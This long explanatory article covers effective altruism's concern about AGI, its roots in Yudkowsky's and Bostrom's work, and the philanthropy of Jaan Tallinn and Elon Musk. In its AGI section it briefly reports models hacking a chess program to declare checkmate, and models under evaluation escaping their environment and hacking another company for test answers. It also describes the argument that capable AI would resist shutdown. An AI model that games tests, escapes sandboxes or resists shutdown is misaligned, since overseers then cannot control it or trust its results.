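# Effective altruism and the technology investors who shared its views on AGI

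## What effective altruists believe about AGI and where the beliefs came from

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. It took its name in Oxford in 2011, and much of its early work concerned global poverty, including which charities save the most lives for a given sum. By 2016 one of its main organisations had ranked artificial intelligence as the world's most pressing problem. The concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many effective altruists expect AGI to arrive, perhaps soon, and think it could kill everyone.

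Several technology investors came to hold much the same view, including Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype; Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Whether these four are effective altruists depends on what the movement is, what its members think about AGI, and how much of that thinking began within the movement.

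### How effective altruists choose a problem

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, led the writing of the closest thing it has to an official definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) divides effective altruism into an intellectual project, working out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and a practical one, using the answers. As a working assumption, "good" means everyone's wellbeing, with each person counting equally.

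The definition does not include a duty to make sacrifices, and 80% of the leaders who answered a survey in 2015 wanted to leave one out. Many members give a lot anyway. By 2019, more than 3,500 people had pledged to give at least a tenth of their income for life. Some members take highly paid jobs so that they can donate much of their pay, which they call earning to give. The definition also contains no claim about AI, so a wholehearted effective altruist could give all their spare money to buy malaria nets and think AGI is a fantasy.

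To choose among problems, members ask how large each one is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly fund, devised this test (it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines the parts precisely enough to multiply them:

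- Scale is the good that would come of solving the whole problem.
- Tractability, or "solvability", is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort on it.
- Neglectedness depends on the money and people already at work. An extra $1 million doubles a field that spends $1 million a year and barely registers in one that spends $1 billion, where others have probably taken the best opportunities.

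The product is the good done per extra dollar or extra worker. A huge and neglected problem can still score low if it is hard to solve. For example, almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a few institutes study how to prevent ageing's causes, but many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

When success is uncertain, effective altruists reason by expected value, multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability. By this rule, a 10% chance of solving an entire problem is worth the same as a certain 10% cut in it. 80,000 Hours calls this a good approximation rather than an exact rule, because a person who dislikes risk would prefer the certain cut. The case for working on AGI depends mostly on this rule, which makes little difference to the case for malaria nets.

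### Ten million dollars, spent two ways

A donor with $10 million could consult the charity evaluator GiveWell, which recommends insecticide-treated nets and publishes its calculations. In an example from Guinea, GiveWell (2021) calculated that $4,500 buys and delivers about 1,000 nets. People use about 795 of them, which protect 1,431 people. Without the nets, around twelve of these people would die each year from any cause. The nets reduce that number to about 11.4 and last 2.1 years, so they prevent 1.3 deaths. GiveWell lowers this figure to one because its spending leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

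The cost of saving a life varies by grant. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) estimates that this grant to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell's largest ever, will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. At a round $5,000 per life, the donor with $10 million would save 2,000 people.

Alternatively, the donor could try to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. About 8 billion people are alive. If the $10 million cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 people in expectation, four times as many as the nets. If it cuts the chance by one in ten million, it saves 800, less than half as many as the nets. The two options save the same number if the cut is one in four million.

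Nobody can tell these probabilities of extinction apart by observation, because there is no sample of planets on which to compare extinction rates. With bed nets, GiveWell can compare child deaths on either side of a provincial border where only one side has new nets.

Greaves and MacAskill, two of the leading advocates of work on the far future, concede the point in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They found no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they relied on judgement. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe in the coming century at no less than 0.1%, and supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. This reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Proportionally, $10 million reduces it by one in ten million, which is equivalent to the 800 lives. The donor should therefore buy nets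 if we count only people now alive and use these figures, which Greaves and MacAskill chose as highly conservative.

On those figures, the case for AI safety therefore depends on people who do not yet exist. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives a simple version of the numbers behind it. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. One ten-millionth of that is 10 million lives, five thousand times as many as the nets save.

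The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at the same Oxford institute, thinks that such estimates can be too high by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity can avoid a catastrophe this century and still suffer one in the next. Many longtermists put this century's existential risk at 15 to 20%. If it stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries, compared with an average of ten thousand in the calculation above. With that one change, the same $10 million would save about 4,000 future people, and its advantage would fall from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of two.

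Longtermists reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a permanently low level. If so, the calculation again gives large numbers. But this is another forecast, and it is no easier to check than the others.

### The argument about AGI

Effective altruists rank AGI above other existential risks, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, updated in 2026, sets out the four main claims behind this ranking.

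**AGI is possible.** Companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, and the economic rewards for success would be vast. 80,000 Hours sees no reason to be confident that they will fail.

**AGI may come soon.** AI systems complete longer and longer software tasks, and coding agents now plan, write and test code themselves. 80,000 Hours expects powerful systems sooner than it did when it began writing about the subject.

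**Its goals may not match ours.** Developers train an AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and training can go wrong. When researchers asked some models to win at chess, the models hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. Developers trained another system to win a simple racing game in which a coin always appeared along the way. When the coin appeared elsewhere, the system swerved off course to get it. Such errors could be fatal in a very capable system, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or rewrites its objective, and if it has more money and computing power, so people would be in its way.

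**Few people work on the problem.** 80,000 Hours estimated the number at about 300 in 2022 and now thinks it is a few thousand, roughly the staff of one American conservation charity. This claim is becoming outdated faster than the others. As late as 2021, Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which was spending under $30 million a year on it.

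Most of the dispute is over AI systems' goals. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their restricted environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to escape. This is good evidence that capable systems will bypass safeguards to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that they want power for its own sake or over the long term. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has seen no substantial evidence of AI systems developing dangerous power-seeking tendencies unprompted.

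Expert estimates therefore vary widely. In 2021 the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so a donor's calculations based on such estimates are just as uncertain.

A person can also accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, someone can think AGI is possible and close but not especially dangerous, or accept the danger and decide that the safest course is to build it first.

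### A concern older than the movement

These beliefs predate effective altruism. Greaves and MacAskill trace the idea of AI as a turning point in history to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, in 1951, and I. J. Good, in the 1960s. It became an organised cause in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, eleven years before effective altruism had a name. The institute's original purpose was to speed up AI. Yudkowsky then began to worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and from 2005 the institute worked on risks that most AI scientists were ignoring. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013.

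Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on how to reason well, much of it about probability and cognitive biases, and in 2009 he set up the site LessWrong. The group that formed around it is known as the rationalist community. It was strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it attracted start-up founders, and one of its main interests was the danger from superintelligence. Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and some critics treat the two as parts of one bundle of ideologies, but each has members who do not identify with the other.

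The phrase "effective altruism" also turns up first in Yudkowsky's circle. In January 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list in that circle, wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism". It compared a $1,000 gift to an AIDS foundation with gifts that might do more lasting good, and gave work towards the singularity (the arrival of superintelligence) as the best example of a more lasting gift. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in 2007. The Oxford group seems to have arrived at the phrase separately, by voting on a list of candidates. MacAskill dates the decision to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for a new umbrella charity.

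Another source of the concern was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. In 2003 he argued that utilitarians should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2005 he founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. Toby Ord, one of the seventeen, later worked there.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, three years after the vote. In its central scenario, an AI of roughly human ability repeatedly improves its own design until it far surpasses people. Whatever its goal, it then gathers resources and removes threats to its survival. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The book introduced the argument to people who had never read a rationalist blog. Greaves and MacAskill list Musk and Altman among the entrepreneurs who voiced concern, citing statements from 2014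 and 2015.

The movement's own institutions took longer to adopt these views. GiveWell (2010) did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors, though the post's author planned to attend the institute's annual summit and was open to changing his mind. Nick Beckstead, who eighteen months later was one of the seventeen, was among the commenters and had "a lot of questions about existential risks."

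In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012), a leading figure in effective altruism, called the institute's claims about its work wrong and poorly argued, and doubted that its staff were suited to the task. He also rejected the simplest form of the expected-value argument for AI safety, that even a small chance of the institute being right was enough to justify supporting it. The institute's executive director, in a comment Karnofsky printed above the post, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet clearly answered.

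Four years later the official view was very different. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that, for 2016, 80,000 Hours scored risks from AI as more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world. It applied the same test of scale, neglectedness and tractability to both, but it measures scale mainly by the effect on future generations. On that assumption, preventing extinction will score higher than fighting malaria almost regardless of the other scores. In 2019 and 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI nearly $10 million. MacAskill lists MIRI's Nate Soares among the leaders who endorse the definition of effective altruism.

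Effective altruism adopted a concern about AGI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already developed, and added money, recruits, and a method for ranking it against other causes.

### Shared belief, influence and membership

An investor who fears AGI may have no other connection with effective altruism. Shared belief means that he and the movement hold the same view, wherever he got it. Influence means that the movement's people or writings changed what he believed or did. Membership means that he calls himself an effective altruist, or takes part in the movement's institutions and follows its methods.

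Any of these can occur without the others, although membership without some influence is hard to imagine. An investor can read Bostrom, become alarmed and start a company without comparing AI with other causes such as malaria. Another can take advice from effective altruists on a single grant and ignore them afterwards, and a third can give away a fortune by their methods while doubting that AGI is near. Investors can also influence the movement, since organisations tend to study what their donors will pay for.

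The order of events is the most solid evidence, though it is better for ruling out influence than for proving it. An investor who feared AGI before December 2011 did not get that fear from a movement called effective altruism, because the movement did not yet have that name. He may well have got it from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, whose followers later joined the movement in large numbers, but that would not show that the movement itself influenced him. After 2014, he could have read the whole argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* without any contact with the movement.

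The investor's own account of his reasons can be stronger evidence, especially if he names the person or text that persuaded him. But investors often give these accounts years later and have an interest in seeming close to the movement or distant from it.

A gift to MIRI doesn't show whether an investor is an effective altruist, because someone who is simply frightened of AI would be just as likely to make one. The investor's other gifts are better evidence. Someone who uses the movement's methods compares causes, so he is likely to have also paid for malaria nets or animal welfare, or to have let grantmakers who make such comparisons choose for him. A stake in an AI company is weaker evidence than a gift, because it could also make him rich.

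The last consideration is whether he used the movement's name. Its absence in the early years means very little. In March 2012 the programmer Jeff Kaufman was choosing among eight possible names and leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". It was not until February 2013 that he added a note to *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman 2012) saying that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

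## Jaan Tallinn: an early funder of research on AI risk

Jaan Tallinn first gave money to reduce the risk from AI in 2009, two years before effective altruism had a name. He is an Estonian programmer with a background in physics. He ran a computer games company in the 1990s, became one of Skype's founding engineers and sold his shares after eBay bought Skype in 2005. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had "arguably done the most" of any technology investor to address the threat, though he was much less well known than Musk.

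### A year of reading and a cheque for $5,000

In 2007 Tallinn came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky which predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years, when superintelligence arrived. According to Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn soon found that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, and he spent most of a year reading them.

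Many of the posts were on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, where they were hard to follow in order. Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast in April 2026, that he wrote his own software to collect Yudkowsky's posts and sort them by date. It also added notes on which links were worth clicking and cut off each comment thread at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying.

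Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in 2009 at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a $5,000 cheque to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. By 2018 he had given the institute, since renamed MIRI, more than $600,000.

Tallinn was persuaded by I. J. Good's argument about recursive self-improvement, which he read in Yudkowsky's posts. It describes an AI that keeps improving itself until nobody can turn it off. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, the transcript of a talk at the movement's San Francisco conference, he explains how he judges such arguments. He looks for a bug, as he would in a program, and if he can't find one, he gives the argument some probability, whoever made it.

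By 2018 this habit had left him with more than one scenario to worry about. In another, deep learning produces systems that match or exceed people but are too opaque to redesign themselves. Humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet, and he expected that to make the world unstable even without an AI rapidly improving itself in a laboratory. He said he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea" of what might go wrong.

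Tallinn's fear of AGI therefore came from the rationalist community, mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The evidence for this is unusually good, because Tallinn named Yudkowsky in both his 2018 and 2026 accounts, and Yudkowsky's memory of their meeting matches them. Tallinn is no longer sure whether he started reading Yudkowsky in 2007 or 2008, but either year is consistent with this explanation.

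### Making the subject respectable

Few academics would discuss the danger from AI in those years, and Tallinn found his reputation at least as useful as his money. People who had ignored the arguments when they came from the Singularity Institute listened to an engineer from Skype. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote in the *New York Times* that he had heard the case many times but took it seriously only when someone with a practical record in software did.

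In 2012 Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn gave it close to $200,000 to start. Its twenty or so researchers also studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that these topics were "really just gateway drugs" that would draw people in through a threat they already accepted, and that he hoped they would stay because of superintelligence.

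Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns publicly, in Massachusetts in 2014. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in the development of the most capable AI systems. Tallinn says the organisers set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen unless governments stepped in. No pause took place. In 2025 the institute published a second statement, which opposed any rush to superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public.

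He also made grants to other people's organisations. He would give a little seed money to capable people who wanted to work on existential risk, then give more if they stayed and did well. By 2018 he was supporting eleven groups with different ideas about AI safety, and had given more than $310,000 to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

Some people in the field thought Tallinn was looking too far ahead. Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, an association that included several groups he funded, argued that society had to deal with present problems such as biased algorithms, and that some of these were early forms of the problems superintelligence might bring. Tallinn told a fellow guest at a Cambridge dinner that he was "not interested in near-term risks."

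### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants

In 2017 Tallinn decided to give much more. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make any money he still had worthless. He asked for help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in the field. In 2019 the charity used about $2 million of his donations to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications, has outside assessors judge them and recommends grants to donors. Tallinn has been the main donor for most of the fund's history.

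The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works in five steps:

1. Organisations apply. Some first receive a quick "speculation grant" from one of a group of people to whom Tallinn has given budgets. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, got $200,000 to distribute. Approval for one of these grants guarantees that the main assessors, called recommenders, can consider the application.
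2. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. The estimate usually falls as the grant grows, because an organisation tends to spend its first dollars on what it needs most.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders. He decides how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar, and this too can fall as the amount rises.
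5. Software combines the two sets of estimates and simulates many ways of delegating the money. Tallinn can then adjust the result.

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 and two recommenders, Anna and Ben. In this invented and much simplified example, the scores measure the value of each extra dollar.

| Who is judging | What they are judging | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Charity X | 10 | 4 |
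| Anna | Charity Y | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | Charity Z | 9 | 5 |
| Tallinn | Money that Anna directs | 10 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Money that Ben directs | 8 | 5 |

Tallinn's three highest scores are 10, 8 and 6, so Anna directs $200,000 and Ben directs $100,000. Anna gives her first $100,000 to X and her second to Y, because Y's first $100,000 scores 6 and X's second scores only 4. Ben gives his share to Z, even if Anna thinks that charity is useless. Under a majority vote, she could have blocked the grant.

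Something like this happened to MIRI in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve recommenders on three panels. The six on the main panel, including Nate Soares of MIRI, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The three on the freedom panel recommended $1.56 million, and the three on the fairness panel recommended nothing. MIRI's total was $1.6 million, most of it promised as a match for other people's donations.

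The drawback is that one recommender's bad judgement can also get an organisation funded, although Tallinn's own estimates limit how much it gets. The fund partly corrects for this with a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose opinions are the average of everyone else's. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 that way.

### How much he gives

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) published a commitment for the five years to 2024. For 2024, he pledged 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or $42 million. He exceeded this amount, reporting $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). That is his personal total, through the fund and otherwise.

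In its 2025 round, the fund recommended $34.3 million, more than the forecast $10–20 million. Nearly $10 million was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere. Tallinn wanted applicants to look for other donors because the fund's money had become, in his words, "ridiculously contested".

About 86% of the 2025 money was for work on AI, based on a count of the recipients and their stated purposes. Biosecurity received nearly half of the remainder, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The freedom panel recommended $14 million, several times the forecast, and the fairness panel recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than forecast. Tallinn had once dismissed near-term risks, so having a fairness panel at all was a change for him. It funded work such as a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell.

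The main round in 2026 was larger again, at $63.6 million, but much of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-funded many of the grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, got $3 million from Moskovitz and $178,000 from Tallinn, who also offered up to $493,000 in matching money. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, got about $1 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for the first AI companies to inspect one another's security.

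These sums were enormous by the standards of 2009 but are tiny compared with what the industry spends. In his conversation with Hsu, Tallinn estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on AI safety.

### Investing in the companies he fears

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge lists him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He led the first funding round of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

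This is in some tension with what he told the Effective Altruism conference in 2018. He supported almost only nonprofits, he said, because anyone who tries to maximise both profit and the good of the world will do neither as well as possible. He added that AGI companies typically promise to do basic research and then turn it into a commercial advantage, "which almost never works". Anthropic's success has since shown that he was wrong about such companies' commercial prospects, but his worry about mixed motives is harder to dismiss.

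There is a reasonable case for investing anyway. If someone is going to build AGI, it matters who does it first, and early money can help a careful team get ahead. According to Tallinn, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, for some time had a plan for DeepMind to gain a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead time to make its system safe. An investor who trusted Hassabis could hope to reduce the danger by helping him gain that lead. Early investors also get to know the founders, and Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011.

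The obvious objection is that this speeds up the race. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who has studied the early laboratories, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that each began by promising to be safer than the last. Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to be more responsible than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Every founder had a good reason to start another company, and as a result more companies were competing.

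Tallinn now gives much the same account, saying that Hassabis's plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. Staff and ideas moved between the companies, none of them could get far ahead, and any company that slowed down alone would drop out of the race. By this account, Anthropic, in which Tallinn invested, helped to undo the plan that had been the best argument for his investment in DeepMind.

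It is unclear how much difference Tallinn's money made. DeepMind and Anthropic might well have raised the money elsewhere, in which case he did little to speed them up. But then the case for investing depends on his influence over the companies, and he doesn't claim much. "I don't think I can make them to do a thing," he said of AI companies in general. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. When Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model in spring 2026, he praised the decision as the first serious sign that companies might restrain themselves, but said he had played no direct part in it. Individual stakeholders had less say as the company grew.

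Press reports sometimes also describe Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI. OpenAI did not name him among its donors when it launched in December 2015, and the Leverhulme Centre's profile of him mentions DeepMind but not OpenAI. He may have made a small or later donation, but nothing he has said about the company suggests a close connection. He told Hsu that he had little idea what went on inside it and had not spoken to Altman for about two years.

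### Whether he is an effective altruist

The organisers of the 2018 conference introduced Tallinn as someone who "has been an effective altruist for many years", and he seemed comfortable with the description. He counted the movement's growth among the things that had gone well since 2010, and told people who wanted to help with AI safety to follow the advice of 80,000 Hours, which he thought would be better than his own. He was a guest at another of the movement's events in 2020.

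He also uses at least one of its methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said he ranks risks by scale, neglectedness and tractability, the framework "the effective altruist movement has adopted". He ranked AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third. But he had made up his mind about AI more than a decade earlier, so the framework can only have confirmed his choice.

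His grants are weaker evidence. The fund supports some of the movement's institutions, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which got $117,000 in 2025. It doesn't pay for malaria nets, as one would expect of a fund whose purpose is humanity's long-term survival. When Hsu's colleague asked Tallinn in 2026 whom he respected in the field, he named Yudkowsky, the leaders of the AI companies and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AGI might arrive, but no one from the Oxford group.

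Tallinn therefore meets the test of membership, because he takes part in the movement's institutions and follows at least some of its methods. But he already held his belief about AGI when he joined. Through the movement he gained allies and a larger audience for his cause, and he provided organisations for its members to work for.

### A call to stop training

Tallinn's strategy has changed as AI has advanced. At first he paid for small research groups and tried to interest academics. Later he and the Future of Life Institute lobbied legislators for safety rules like those in other industries, but he concedes that this has made little progress with the present US administration. By April 2026 he was trying to create public demand for rules to make it easier for politicians to act.

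Tallinn expects AGI within years rather than decades. He mostly defers on dates to *AI 2027*, whose authors he helps to fund. He avoids giving a probability of catastrophe, partly because he doesn't want to make a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he did say that if he gave up working on the problem and spent his time dancing, his main hobby, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something."

In early December 2026 he went further in an interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control, and thinks no government has yet understood this. His reason was still recursive self-improvement, the argument he had found in Yudkowsky's posts almost twenty years earlier. He said AI is helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop."

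Tallinn asked for a moratorium on training new models. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he argued that people could keep using existing ones while they prepared to take the next steps more carefully. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

The BBC noted that some critics see the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the largest companies to protect their lead, and its dire predictions as advertising. The first criticism could apply to Tallinn, a major investor in Anthropic, because a ban on training would stop newcomers from catching up with the company. But a ban would also stop Anthropic from building the better models its shareholders are counting on, so he could lose a great deal of money if governments did as he asked.

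## Elon Musk: agreement with the ideas, distance from the movement

Elon Musk wanted to send people to Mars long before he worried about AI. According to Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania*, he gave $5,000 in 2001 to the Mars Society, which campaigns for settling the planet, and started SpaceX the following year. By 2012 he was describing Mars as a place where human consciousness could survive if a world war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. He then added AI to these dangers after a conversation in a factory canteen.

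### Where his fear of AGI came from

According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Musk met Demis Hassabis of DeepMind at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis visited SpaceX's rocket factory. When Musk explained why he wanted to reach Mars, Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines might also decide to dispose of humanity. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. Soon afterwards he invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

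Benzinga's *Elon Musk Called AI An Existential Risk For Human Civilization* repeats a New York Times version in which Hassabis added that Mars would not be a refuge if the machines followed people there.

Isaacson also quotes Hassabis on the visit, so this story doesn't depend on Musk alone. We have only Musk's word for why he invested, but he gave his reason as early as 2014, when he told CNBC that he wasn't looking for a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on."

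The evidence on Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is weaker. Musk often stayed at Page's house and kept bringing up the dangers of AI. Isaacson places their worst argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that AI without safeguards could wipe out humanity, and Page answered that machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution. Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

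Musk told a harsher version under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk dated the conversation to 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI.

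The harsher wording comes from Musk's testimony, and presenting OpenAI as a response to Page's indifference helped his case. But he didn't make up the quarrel for the trial, because Isaacson published an account of it the year before Musk sued. Whichever date is right, the argument came after Hassabis's warning. The argument seems to have changed Musk's view of who should control AI more than his view of whether AI was dangerous. When Google set out to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, Musk tried to raise the money to stop the sale but failed.

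Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came later still. When Musk publicly recommended the book in 2014, he had already owned part of DeepMind for about two years. Bostrom could have given him better arguments for his fear, but Musk was already afraid before the book came out.

Effective altruism had its name by 2012, if only just, so the timing doesn't rule it out as Musk's source. But Hassabis was speaking as the head of an AI company. Hassabis had known Tallinn since about 2011, and Tallinn had read Yudkowsky, so some of the rationalist community's thinking may have reached Musk through Tallinn and Hassabis, though this is a guess.

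### Ten million dollars for AI safety

Musk was soon helping the organisations that Tallinn had set up. By January 2015 he was an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. CSER (2015) also records that in the same month he attended a conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute organised and Tallinn paid for.

The institute circulated an open letter among conference attendees and published it on 12 January. The letter described the possible benefits of AI, including an end to disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to avoid the pitfalls. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed it, as did DeepMind's founders and senior researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

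Within days Musk promised the institute $10 million for such research, saying he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants and 37 shared about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million of this, so Musk's part was a little under $6 million. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of his donation for whichever lines of work turned out best.

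Some of the projects dealt directly with superintelligence. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values, and three teams worked on how an AI could learn what people want by observing them. Others were closer to ordinary computer science or policy, such as Manuela Veloso's work at Carnegie Mellon University on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Projects also covered autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

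Effective altruists helped decide where Musk's money went. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the panel that reviewed the grant proposals. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says he argued for eleven proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations within the movement, and Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that they would have done similar work anyway.

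By then the programme had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy's staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine more were promising, though they had not studied them in depth. The staff had also become more worried that some researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

The grants were early funding for a very small field, and they made the subject more respectable among academics. They are poor evidence that Musk was an effective altruist, because he already feared AI.

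That summer he spoke at the movement's conference, Effective Altruism Global, at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. He sat on a panel about the risks of AI with Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* quotes a journalist who called the panel the "most hyped event" there. Musk had announced the gift about half a year earlier, so the conference can't have prompted it. The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk’s Number* reports that he met William MacAskill at the conference.

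### A poker player and a philosopher

Igor Kurganov probably came closer than anyone to bringing Musk's fortune into the movement. He had won more than $18 million as a professional poker player and co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which recommends cost-effective charities. In February 2022, Bloomberg reported in *Elon Musk donates USD5.7 billion* that Musk had recently enlisted him to consider grant proposals and stay in touch with recipients.

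The Wall Street Journal published a more dramatic account that July, which Prater summarises in *Elon Musk reportedly wanted to entrust his fortune* (2022). Musk and Kurganov had talked late into the night about effective altruism, and Musk had pledged more than $5 billion for Kurganov to direct to charity. Musk then told Jared Birchall, who ran his family office, that he wanted Kurganov to take over his entire $230 billion fortune and lead his giving. "Elon, you can't," Birchall replied. Kurganov never got control of the fortune and stopped advising Musk around the beginning of June 2022.

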